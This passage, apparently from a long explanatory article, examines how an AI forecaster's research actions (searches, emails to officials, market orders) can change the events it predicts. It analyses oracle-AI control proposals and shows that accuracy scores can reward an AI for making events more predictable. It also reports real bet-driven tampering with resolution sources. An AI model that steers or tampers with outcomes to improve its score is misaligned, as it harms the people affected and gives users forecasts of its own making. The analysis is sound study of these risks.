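# How an AI Forecaster's Research Can Change the Events It Forecasts

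## How AI forecasters do research and what counts as changing an event

An AI forecaster is a language model and its surrounding code, which developers call a scaffold, that together give probabilities for future events. The scaffold calls the model, runs the tools that the model selects and passes the results back. When someone asks such a system whether a company will list its shares by March, it searches the news, opens pages, looks up figures and searches again before giving a probability. The best systems now score about as well as professional human forecasters, and some also trade.

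A research action is a search, page load, database query, message or market order that the forecaster makes before its forecast in order to learn something. Most research actions reach something outside the forecaster. For example, a web server delivers a page, an official opens an email, or a trader sees an order. This usually has no further effect, but it could change the event being forecast before any forecast exists. People have long known that a published forecast can change an event, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank.

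Builders of AI forecasters have described their research procedures in detail, which provides direct evidence of how AI does this research. There is much less evidence that research changes events, and most of it is about people and markets rather than AI.

In a hypothetical case, a town council has scheduled a vote on a new stadium, and someone asks an AI forecaster whether the council will postpone the vote by 30 June. The forecaster can read the agenda on the town's website, email the town clerk, and buy contracts in a small prediction market on the same question.

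### The research loop

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster called BLF. Its scaffold gives the model the question and a starting probability of 0.5. The model then returns an action and an updated statement of belief, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. The action may be a web search, a request for a particular page, a query to a data source such as Yahoo Finance, or the submission of a final answer. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or after ten steps. BLF runs this loop five times for each question and averages the answers, so a question can take up to fifty steps.

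Nobody writes the list of queries in advance. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, write the process as a chain,

q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p,

where q is the question, each E is a batch of evidence and p is the probability. The model decides at each stage whether to search and for what, in the light of what it has already found. In their system a supervisor then reads the reasoning from several independent runs, looks for disagreements and issues further queries to settle them. In the council case a first search might turn up a news story about a late traffic study. The next query would concern the study, and a third action might fetch the agenda to see whether the stadium item is still there.

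One of Murphy's test questions was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. The five runs differed widely. In one, the model found that the site uses static maps rather than Google's live ones, and it became sceptical that the change would come in time.

Commercial systems search more widely. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents (additional model instances with their own tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

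The instructions that start such a run normally include the rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, gives its own bots the question, some background, the criteria that will settle it, a summary of recent news and the date. The winner of its spring 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2, also opens the links in the resolution rules, according to its maker, and so visits the page that will decide the answer. It takes screenshots and gives them to a model, while several commercial research services work in parallel.

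### Resolution, scores and prices

After the deadline somebody rules on whether the event happened, using the rules and sources that the question names. That ruling is the resolution. Write Y = 1 if the event happened and Y = 0 if it did not. The Brier score of a forecast p is then

(p − Y)²,

and lower is better. A forecaster that puts the postponement at 0.3 scores 0.49 if the council postpones and 0.09 if it does not. One that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the chance of the event is fixed at some value, stating that value gives the lowest score on average, so the rule rewards an honest forecast. The proviso that the chance is fixed matters a good deal once the forecaster can act.

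Research improves these scores. Murphy reports results on a rescaled Brier score where higher is better, with 100 for perfection and 50 for always answering 0.5. Without web search, BLF lost 4.6 points overall and 8.4 points on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. Replacing step-by-step search with a single batch of queries lowered the score by 3.8 points overall, but the loss came from statistical time series, and Murphy found no significant difference on the market questions. In a survey of 39 bot makers, Metaculus (2026) found that bots using more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), and that winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest. A correlation in so small a group is weak evidence that research caused the higher scores. Still, a developer who wants a better score has good reason to allow more research,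 which also means more contact with the outside world.

The best AI forecasters appear to be roughly on par with elite human forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that two AI systems finished ahead of all 600-plus human entrants in a separate contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also puts several systems level with elite human forecasters,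 although ForecastBench last collected human predictions in 2024.

A prediction market puts a price on the same kind of question. A contract usually pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% probability. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% has a reason to buy, and buying tends to push the price up. In a thin market, where few people are offering to trade, a small order can move the price a lot. AI forecasters also read these prices. Giving BLF the market price as a starting point raised its score on market questions by 7.1 points.

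### Four kinds of research action

Research actions fall into four kinds: searches and page loads, database or price queries, messages to people, and market orders. They differ widely in who can notice them.

Every system described above does most of its research through searches and page loads, which attract the least attention. The search company receives the query. A website's owner can see from the server log that someone requested a page, and when, but seldom why. One more request is insignificant on a large news site. But the council's June agenda might get only a dozen visits a week, so whoever maintains that site could notice a run of requests, especially if many forecasters are working on the same question. Wilson counts 274 bots in the summer tournament. Much of this traffic never reaches the original sites, because a bot that buys news summaries from a supplier sends its queries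 to the supplier and may not visit the newspaper's site.

Database and price queries go to whoever runs the database, such as a statistics office, a data vendor or an exchange. The operator can log these queries, but other users ordinarily can't see them. Some developers use stored copies of the data, so the operator doesn't see the queries either. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained its agent using stored copies of outside sources, including 1.32 terabytes of Wikipedia text and revision history. It did this because live requests would have taken around nine years, but it also kept the agent's lookups inside Mantic's own databases.

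A message is meant to be noticed. A clerk who gets an email asking whether a vote might be postponed learns that somebody thinks a postponement is likely enough to ask about. The clerk may mention it to the mayor or a local reporter, or check the file. Replying can also affect the event, because an official who has written "the vote will go ahead" may find it harder to postpone it. Neither Murphy's list of tools nor the search procedure that Alur and colleagues describe includes a way to write to anyone, so there is little documented practice to draw on. A forecaster built on a general-purpose agent with an email account could send such messages.

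Market orders are visible to the most people. The exchange sees the order, other traders see the price move, and on Polymarket, a prediction market that settles trades on a public blockchain, anyone can trace a bet to the wallet that placed it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, used such traces to identify 556 wallets with suspicious long-shot wins. According to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), the group's co-founder David Szakonyi cautioned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets. One unusual order can therefore prompt others from traders who know nothing about the event.

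An order counts as research if the forecaster places it to learn something, such as whether anyone will sell at 30 cents and how quickly the price falls back afterwards, which gives some idea of how sure the other traders are. A trade placed to profit from a finished forecast does not count. In practice the two can overlap. A company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. If a system like that trades and forecasts the same questions every day, the prices it reads will partly reflect its own earlier orders.

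### The observer effect

An action that someone could notice may still change nothing. Defining a change requires separating two questions that ordinary language often confuses. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the difference with an election. One question is whether a weak economy in 2027 is more likely if Democrats win in 2026. The other is whether voting for Democrats hurts the economy. The answer to the first may be yes, but a bad economy could be the reason they won, so that answer does not settle the second.

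Comparing the questions on which a forecaster emailed the clerk with those on which it didn't can mislead in the same way. Suppose the forecaster emails whenever the agenda looks odd, for example because the stadium item has no supporting documents, and only then. Suppose also that the council postpones 60% of the time when the agenda looks odd and 10% of the time otherwise. Postponements will then be six times as common after an email even if the emails have no effect, because missing documents both prompt the email and make a delay more likely.

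The notation do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, removes the ambiguity. It means that the action a is taken, whatever else holds. The forecaster sends the email whether the agenda looks odd or not. The observer effect of an action is then

P(Y = 1 | do(a)) − P(Y = 1 | do(no action)),

the chance of the event if the forecaster takes the action, minus the chance if it refrains. If the clerk merely answers the email, the chance of postponement with an email in every case is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. It is also 0.30 with no emails at all, and the observer effect is zero. Suppose instead that the question prompts the clerk to look at the file and discover that the town gave too little public notice of the vote, and that this adds three percentage points to the chance of postponement in both kinds of case. The first figure becomes 0.33 and the observer effect is 0.03.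 It can just as well be negative, for example if the email reminds the clerk to chase the missing documents and the vote goes ahead on time.

In this formula, P is the chance that the council postpones, not the forecaster's estimate of that chance. Reading the agenda may move the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 without changing the council's plans. In that case the forecaster has only learned something, and the observer effect is zero because P is unchanged.

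Measuring the difference is harder than defining it, because the council meets only once. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Alexander explains that they can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and see how the outcomes differ. Real events can't be replayed, so an investigator has to assign actions at random across many similar questions or trace how an action reached the people who decided.

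### The event and the source that settles it

A forecaster's score depends on how the question resolves, which depends on a particular report, count or web page. Someone can change that source without changing the event.

In November 2025 Polymarket traders were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The market relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Under the rules of a related contract, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, an intersection in the town would count as captured if any part of it was red on ISW's map. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported that someone edited the map on 15 November to show a Russian advance that had not happened. The bet paid out, and the advance then vanished from the map. ISW (2025)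 confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that traders had put $1.3 million into the market and that Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town at the time of publication.

Someone may also have tampered with a thermometer in Paris to win a bet. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who staked $119 on the city's temperature passing 64 degrees Fahrenheit on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, which implies a price of about half a cent per contract. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike that no other station in the area recorded. Police were still investigating the suspected tampering in April, and Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport.

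Neither case involves an AI forecaster, and whoever edited the map was not doing research. But the cases show that a question can resolve differently from what happened, even with real money at stake. Write R = 1 if the question resolves as "yes". Myrnohrad had not been captured (Y = 0), but the question resolved as "yes" (R = 1). The Brier score uses R, so a forecaster that had given the capture a probability of 0.01 would have scored 0.98, close to the worst possible, even though it was right about the war. An observer effect is a change in the chance that Y = 1. If the chance that R = 1 changes but Y does not, only the resolution source has been affected.

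An innocent inquiry could also produce one of those. Suppose the council decides on 28 June to postpone, and the forecasting question's rules require a public notice by 30 June. The clerk would normally post the notice in July. An email from the forecaster on 29 June prompts the clerk to post it that afternoon, so the question resolves "yes" instead of "no", even though the council's decision is the same.

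For some questions, the event and the source that settles it are the same. When the question is whether WorldAtlas.com displays a certain name, the site's own page is both. If BLF had been able to write to the site's editors and ask when they planned to redraw their maps, it would have been asking the people who could make the answer "yes".

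## How research actions differ from a published forecast

When the AI forecaster in the council example emails the town clerk, the email is a research action, A. The clerk's reply is a signal, S. The forecaster uses it to produce a forecast F, and some time later the council postpones the vote or goes ahead, which settles the event Y. A causal graph has an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. Here the arrows are

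A → S → F → Y and A → Y.

The arrow from F to Y is the published-forecast effect. The local paper might print the forecast, for example, and the mayor might respond by phoning wavering councillors. The direct arrow from A to Y is the observer effect, as when the email prompts the clerk to check the file. (The state of the file also affects both the reply and the vote, which is why the reply is worth having.)

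Suppose the forecaster's owner keeps the forecast secret until July. Nobody can react to it before then, so the arrow from F to Y disappears. The arrow from A to Y remains because the clerk has already read the email. Delaying publication or showing the forecast to only one customer doesn't remove that arrow either. The email has the same effect on the vote even if the program crashes after sending it and never produces a forecast.

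The work described below is theoretical, apart from one small experiment with a neural network and 26 invented companies. None of it measures how deployed AI forecasters affect events.

### Forecasts that change their own event

Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let f(p) be the chance of the event when the forecaster announces the probability p. The announcement is accurate only if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point.

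Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper announces a 30% chance of a run, the actual chance is 24.6%, so the announcement is wrong. Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would be right, and the newspaper's choice among them determines how likely a run is. If f is continuous (has no jumps), it has at least one fixed point, which is an announcement that matches the resulting chance of a run. It has exactly one if the chance also always changes by less than some fixed fraction of the change in the announcement.

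If f has a jump, there may be no accurate announcement. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always keeps cases low. If the forecast is above one half, the true chance is therefore 0. If it is one half or less, there is no distancing and the true chance is 1, so every possible forecast is wrong.

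### Calibration after a research action

A research action doesn't create this problem for the final forecast. By the time the forecaster states a number, it has already sent the email, and whatever the email did to the vote is now a fact like any other. As long as nobody reads the forecast before the vote, the chance of postponement given the email and the reply,

P(Y = 1 | do(a), S),

is the same whatever number the forecaster states. It can simply state that chance, without looking for a fixed point.

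In the earlier figures, an email adds three percentage points to the chance of postponement. Across many towns with the same kind of vote, a forecaster that emails every clerk should forecast a probability of 0.63 where the agenda looks odd and 0.13 elsewhere, and 63% and 13% of those votes will be postponed. A forecaster that never emails anyone should forecast 0.60 and 0.10, which will also match the postponement rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, which means that events given a certain probability happen that often. Neither track record shows that the emails caused three extra postponements per hundred votes.

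If p was the true chance of every event to which the forecaster gave p, a share p of those events will happen, apart from luck. This holds whether or not the research changed that chance, so finding the effect would require a comparison group of similar towns that got no email.

The argument assumes that the forecaster allows for its own effect. One that overlooks it would forecast 60% in towns where 63% of votes are delayed. This gap would appear in its record, but it would take roughly a thousand such questions to distinguish it from luck. A developer who adjusts the forecasts to fit past results would also remove the gap without learning what caused it. If the forecaster trains on live questions where it sent emails, it will learn to forecast 63% even if it doesn't understand its influence. It can't learn this from a backtest, because research on a settled question comes too late to change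 the event.

The fixed-point problem can also return before the forecast is final, if the forecaster keeps a running estimate as Murphy's BLF does. Suppose the forecaster emails the clerk only if that estimate is above 0.5. The chance of postponement is 0.52 without an email and 0.45 with one, because the email reminds the clerk to chase some missing documents. Any estimate above 0.5 leads to an email, which makes 0.45 correct, and any other estimate leads to no email, which makes 0.52 correct. As in the Covid example, no running estimate can be accurate if it has to account for the forecaster's own next step. The final forecast doesn't have this problem because no further action depends on it.

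Published forecasts can also change events and still prove accurate. Self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", as King and Mertens put it in an article on the ethics of prediction. If the newspaper's AI announces a 90% chance of a run for many banks like the one above, nine in ten will suffer one and the AI's record will look excellent. A good track record is therefore weak evidence that either publishing forecasts or taking research actions is harmless. But some published forecasts defeat themselves and are visibly wrong. After a research action, an accurate final forecast is always possible if nobody reacts to it, so a capable forecaster can avoid errors that would reveal the action's effect.

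### When the user wanted a different probability

An accurate forecast may still not give the probability a reader needs. A hotel owner deciding how many rooms to hold for the night of the vote wants the current chance of a postponement, including any effect of the email. Someone assessing how well the town prepares its votes wants the chance before anyone interfered, so for them 0.63 is three percentage points too high.

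The error can be much larger in a single case. Suppose the clerk replies, "Thank you, we have just noticed that we gave too little public notice." The forecaster now correctly puts the chance of postponement at 0.95. Without the email, the mistake would have gone unnoticed and the chance would have been 0.60, so the effect in this town is 35 percentage points. If one email in twelve has this result and the others change nothing, the average effect is still only about three points.

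The score can't correct this mistake, because the question resolves on what the council does after the email, and nobody can observe how it would have voted without the email. A forecaster that gave the user the no-research probability of 0.60 would usually get a worse Brier score.

*prediction performativity and potential outcomes* argues that performativity makes the idea of an accurate published prediction ambiguous. For example, a seemingly accurate prediction of high unemployment risk can be self-fulfilling. Research actions add a practical difficulty, because a user who doesn't know about the email has no reason to ask whether the forecaster's probability includes its effect. A forecaster could report the probabilities with and without the email, but nobody could check the one without it on that question.

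### Timing, content and audience

A publisher can read a finished forecast and decide that it is too sensitive to release, but research actions take effect as they happen. If the forecaster sends an email during its research, it is too late to withdraw that email by the time anyone sees the forecast.

Research actions also differ from a published forecast in content. A forecast is a number, and people react differently to 10% and 90%. An email asking whether a vote might slip contains no number, and the clerk has to guess why somebody is asking. For this reason, most research actions probably affect events less than a prominent forecast does. But a question can be more specific. A published forecast of 30% would be very unlikely to make the clerk check the notice period, while an email asking about it very well might.

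A published forecast reaches customers or the public, most of whom have no say in the event. When a forecaster does research, it contacts people who are likely to know the answer, and these are often the people who will decide the outcome. Even a forecaster with one customer and no public profile can therefore reach officials such as a clerk or a mayor.

Published forecasts are also much easier to audit. Anyone can look up the number and its date, and ask whether people acted on it. The evidence about research is scattered. The developer may have a log of every query and message, but it doesn't record what the recipients did next. The clerk knows that she opened the file after getting an email, but not that an AI forecaster sent the email or that several other forecasters wrote to her colleagues. The customer may get a list of cited sources, which may leave out failed searches and useless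 pages. To establish an observer effect, an auditor would need both the developer's log and the recipients' account of what they did.

### The early debate about oracles

AI safety researchers have discussed a similar problem since at least 2008 in work on oracle AIs, which are systems that only answer questions. An oracle is appealing because it should be safer than a system that acts in the world on its own.

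Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued against this in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that an oracle needs the goal of answering questions, which leads to subgoals such as acquiring the necessary information. Forbidding all effects except those of the answers doesn't work either, because any computer affects its surroundings, even just by spinning a hard drive. Somebody has to specify which effects count, and Yudkowsky thought this was a large part of the original problem.

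An April 2011 forum thread, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, discussed what such a system might do before it gives an answer. The opening post proposed a system that would only predict the next item in a sequence. One commenter replied that people find such ideas attractive because they picture a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its input, computes and writes its output without contact with the world in between. The commenter argued that a real system would interact with people "in the interim between input and output", asking for clarification, resources and assistance, and would realise that manipulating the outside world was a permitted way of doing its job.

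The post's author answered that the proposed AI could not ask for anything, because nobody would put questions to it in natural language and it would have nothing to clarify. Another participant objected more generally to the idea that an AI will get whatever information it needs, arguing that a program that searches chess positions won't physically attack its opponent to win. A third commenter said that a forecaster can already act on the world through its outputs, and that any manipulation would probably start there.

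The author's reply was correct only for a system with no way to send a request. Developers have since built AI forecasters that send dozens of requests between the question and the answer. The commenter was right about the timing, though this doesn't show that such systems will use their requests to manipulate anyone.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had much the same disagreement a few weeks later, in a phone call and a series of emails. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, saw no reason why a computer couldn't calculate the results of different actions and report them instead of acting. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor to AI safety work, replied that the process of calculating the answer must also be safe. In his extreme example, a machine turns the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer.

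Karnofsky responded with a two-line program that feeds data into a prediction function and prints the result. It works like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn accepted that he hadn't considered this scenario, but called it unstable because somebody could connect the predictor to a simple "master" program that repeatedly requests an action from it and carries that action out. A modern scaffold works in roughly this way, although its purpose is only to answer a question. Karnofsky's program avoids the risks of research actions because it already has its data. Once the model can choose what data to fetch, Tallinn's concern about the calculation applies, though in a much milder form.

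### Counterfactual oracles

The best-known technical proposal for a safe oracle addresses only the oracle's answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is in a perfect box and can affect the world only through its answers, then proposes ways to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers.

In their counterfactual oracle, an automatic system occasionally hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. The system waits for the outcome, scores the hidden answer and rewards the oracle. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Write I = 1 for an erasure and I = 0 otherwise. The reward is then

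I × (score of the answer).

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen in that case. For a yes-or-no event, this prediction is P(Y = 1 | erasure). That probability doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, so the fixed-point problem disappears.

One experiment tested this design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if the predictions stayed hidden. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An accurate public prediction would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. The design therefore removes the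 incentive to influence the world, but makes predictions about the actual world less accurate.

A forecaster with tools can email the clerk, receive a reply and give an answer before the system decides whether to hide that answer. Hiding the answer doesn't undo the email, so in the cases that earn a reward, the clerk has still read it, and the best answer is now P(Y = 1 | do(a), S, erasure). If the email made the vote easier to predict, the forecaster receives the full benefit. The designers could also hide the email from the clerk, but then the forecaster would have no reply to learn from. Armstrong and O'Rourke leave the study of AI systems that can do more than answer questions to later research.

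Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the answer to a short list of safe options such as "yes" and "no". A forecaster's final probability could fit on such a list, but its search queries and emails are also outputs, and they can contain any text. The design also requires the oracle to optimize only the reward for its next output, because messages that are safe individually might be dangerous in combination. A research loop breaks this condition if one final score rewards every step.

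Later versions of the counterfactual oracle have a similar gap. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads it, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. This removes the incentive to influence events through a research action only if the two copies separate before the action. If they separate when somebody reads the answer, the clerk gets the email in both. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in a planning world, a model that the system uses to choose its answers. A designer could specify a planning world in which the email has no effect on the clerk, but the forecast would then depend on how well the model represents a council that nobody contacted.

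Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, discuss a more radical alternative, an oracle that predicts a world in which no oracle exists. That world would contain no emails from an oracle, so this prediction comes closest to the no-research probability that some users want. But they point out that nobody can resolve questions in such a world, so it is unclear how to train the system. They also note that operators who don't get an answer will probably ask again, and that other oracles may be working on the same question. Similarly, hiding one forecaster's answer does not undo any effects of the emails that other forecasters have sent.

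They also say that a prediction affects events only through other agents. This is plausible for predictions, which have no effect until someone reads them. But a page load can have an effect without a reader, because the request itself can raise a visitor count.

### Conditional forecasts

Another approach is to forecast the event separately for each way people might respond. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people's reaction is "the causal pathway by which a prediction affects outcomes", so a forecast that specifies the reaction is no longer performative. However, this approach gives predictors a new incentive to steer people's decision, which Hudson addresses by making the predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

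In Hudson's model, each decision has a fixed distribution of outcomes, and the predictors choose only what to report. That is reasonable for a system that can only report. Suppose, however, that the mayor asks how likely the stadium is to open by 2030 if the council votes in June, and how likely if it votes in September. The forecaster emails the builder to ask whether a September vote would leave enough time. The builder, who hadn't heard about a possible delay, takes another job for the autumn, which lowers the chance of opening by 2030 after a September vote. Even if the forecaster reports both probabilities accurately, the mayor may choose June because of a problem that the forecaster's question created.

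Boeken and colleagues show that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the event only through the reaction D (which they call A, used here for the research action) and no hidden factor affects both D and the event. The chance of the event given D is then the same whatever the forecast is. Conversely, they prove that if the causal graph is all that anyone knows, only this kind of separation between forecast and event guarantees a correct forecast. In their Covid example, the correct conditional forecast is that cases will certainly be high without distancing and certainly be low with it.

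Conditioning on D blocks the path from the forecast to the event, but the arrow from research actions (A) to the event (Y) doesn't pass through D. An appendix to the paper partly addresses this by letting the forecast depend on background information, which may share causes with the event. If that information includes every research action and its result, the forecaster can aim for P(Y = 1 | D, do(a), S), which again doesn't depend on the probability it states. This extends the calibration argument to forecasts that people read and react to.

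However, the background information in their model comes from outside, while an AI forecaster chooses its own searches and messages. Two forecasters could start with the same question, contact different people and leave the event with different probabilities, and both forecasts could be accurate. The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists after the research, even if the research changed the event's probability.

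The older theory of scoring rules excluded both possibilities. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumed neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. The work on oracles and conditional forecasts described here dropped that assumption for the forecast but generally kept it for what the forecaster does beforehand.

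## When an accuracy score rewards changing the event

Developers usually judge an AI forecaster by its average Brier score over many questions. A research action can improve that average by giving the forecaster more information about an event or by making the event itself easier to predict. We can separate these two gains with simple algebra. What follows is theory about any forecaster, human or AI, except for some small simulations with neural networks and a study of traders on Polymarket.

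### Splitting the improvement

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has probability q and says so. It scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so its expected score is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

This is 0.25 when q is 0.5, 0.16 when q is 0.8 and less than 0.05 when q is 0.95. The forecaster makes no mistakes in any of these cases, and the values differ only because some events are harder to predict than others.

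In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) use this formula to show that people who want a low average should avoid uncertain questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question where the chance is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know the chance exactly. A forecaster that has to answer every question can't skip these, but if it can influence the event, it may be able to push the chance out of that range.

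Let p₀ be the chance of the event if the forecaster does nothing, and pₐ the chance if it takes action a. The observer effect is then pₐ − p₀. Without the action, the forecaster states p₀ and expects a score of p₀(1 − p₀). With it, the forecaster states a revised probability q, which depends on what the research turns up. If these revised forecasts are calibrated, they average pₐ, and the expected score is

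E[q(1 − q)] = pₐ − E[q²] = pₐ(1 − pₐ) − Var(q).

Here E is the average over everything the research might reveal, and Var(q) is the variance of the revised forecasts, which is their average squared distance from pₐ. Since lower scores are better, the expected improvement is

[p₀(1 − p₀) − pₐ(1 − pₐ)] + Var(q).

The bracket is the intervention term, which is zero if the action doesn't change the event's probability. The variance is the information term, which is zero if the forecaster would give the same probability whatever it found.

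### The search and the email

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the council will postpone the stadium vote, so p₀ = 0.5. The forecaster could search the local news, which would not affect the council but would move the forecast to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Each revised forecast is 0.2 from the average, so the information term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.21.

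The forecaster could instead email the clerk. Suppose nobody replies, but the email sets off a review that raises the chance of postponement to 0.8, and the forecaster knows that emails have this effect. It has learned nothing about the council's plans, but its expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. This gain of 0.09 is more than twice the gain from the search.

Other scoring rules have the same property as the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the search gains 0.08 and the email 0.19. As Hudson notes, every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only an honest forecast gets the best expected score) gives a higher expected score when outcomes are more certain.

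The intervention term can also be written as

(pₐ − 0.5)² − (p₀ − 0.5)²,

so it is positive whenever the action moves the probability further from one half. An email that lowered the chance of postponement to 0.2 would gain the same 0.09. The forecaster benefits from a more predictable vote, whichever way the vote goes.

An action that makes the event less predictable has a negative intervention term. If the chance of a postponement is 0.8 and an email reminds the clerk to chase the missing documents, the chance might fall to 0.5, which worsens the expected score by 0.09. But the expected score may still improve overall if the forecaster learns enough from the reply. Suppose the chance falls only to 0.6, and the reply moves the forecast to 0.9 with probability 5/8 and to 0.1 with probability 3/8. The information term is 0.15 and the intervention term is −0.08, so the email improves the score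 by 0.07 while making the vote harder for everyone else to predict.

| Action | Chance before | Chance after | Revised forecast | Intervention term | Information term | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Email that sets off a review, no reply | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Email that acts as a reminder, no reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
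| Email that acts as a reminder, useful reply | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Real effects would usually be much smaller than these. From a starting point of 0.5, an effect of three percentage points improves the expected score by only 0.0009. The same effect changes the score more when the starting probability is further from 0.5. In the earlier example, an email added three points to a 60% chance of postponement in towns where the agenda looked odd and to a 10% chance elsewhere. This improves the expected score by 0.0069 in the towns with odd agendas and worsens it by 0.0231 in the others. If an email brought no useful reply, a forecaster optimizing only for its score would therefore write only to towns with odd agendas. In general, a small effect improves the expected score when it makes a likely event more likely or an unlikely event less likely.

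### Why the score can't separate the two gains

A forecaster that changes events can be as well calibrated as one that only observes them, and can earn exactly the same score. Suppose one forecaster can push these evenly balanced votes either way, and it moves the probability up to 0.8 in half the towns and down to 0.2 in the rest. A second forecaster has no effect on anyone, but an excellent news source leads it to forecast 0.8 in half the towns and 0.2 in the rest.

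Both forecasters give a 0.8 chance of postponement for half of the votes, and 80% of those votes are postponed. They give a 0.2 chance for the other half, and 20% of those are postponed. Each has an average Brier score of 0.16. Any score calculated only from forecasts and outcomes will be the same for both, because their forecasts and outcomes follow the same pattern.

A large information term doesn't prove that the forecaster merely observed something, because the split compares only average probabilities. Suppose the email prompts the mayor to settle the matter that afternoon, with postponement as likely as before, and the clerk reports the decision. The average chance is still 0.5, so the intervention term is zero. Because the forecaster now knows the answer, the formula counts the whole gain of 0.25 as information. But the email caused the decision, and some towns will have decided differently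 than they would have without it.

The gain also depends on whether the forecaster knows about its own influence. If it still says 0.5 after raising the chance to 0.8, its expected score stays at 0.25 and it gains nothing. But a forecaster that says 0.6 and unknowingly raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.63 improves its expected score by 0.006, almost as much as one that understands the effect. An accuracy score can therefore reward an action that nobody intended as manipulation. Whether training would make such actions more common depends on which actions receive credit for the score.

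### Paying for good outcomes

One response is to pay forecasters in a way that makes harmful influence unprofitable. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They call a prediction mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal, the person or organisation that pays for the forecasts and cares about the outcome. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

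A simple example, which is not from their paper, shows how such a rule can work. Suppose the town wants the stadium vote to happen on time. It pays the forecaster $1 minus its Brier score, plus a bonus of $1 if the vote isn't postponed. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best policy. If the chance of postponement is p, an honest forecaster expects

1 − p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 1 + (1 − p)²

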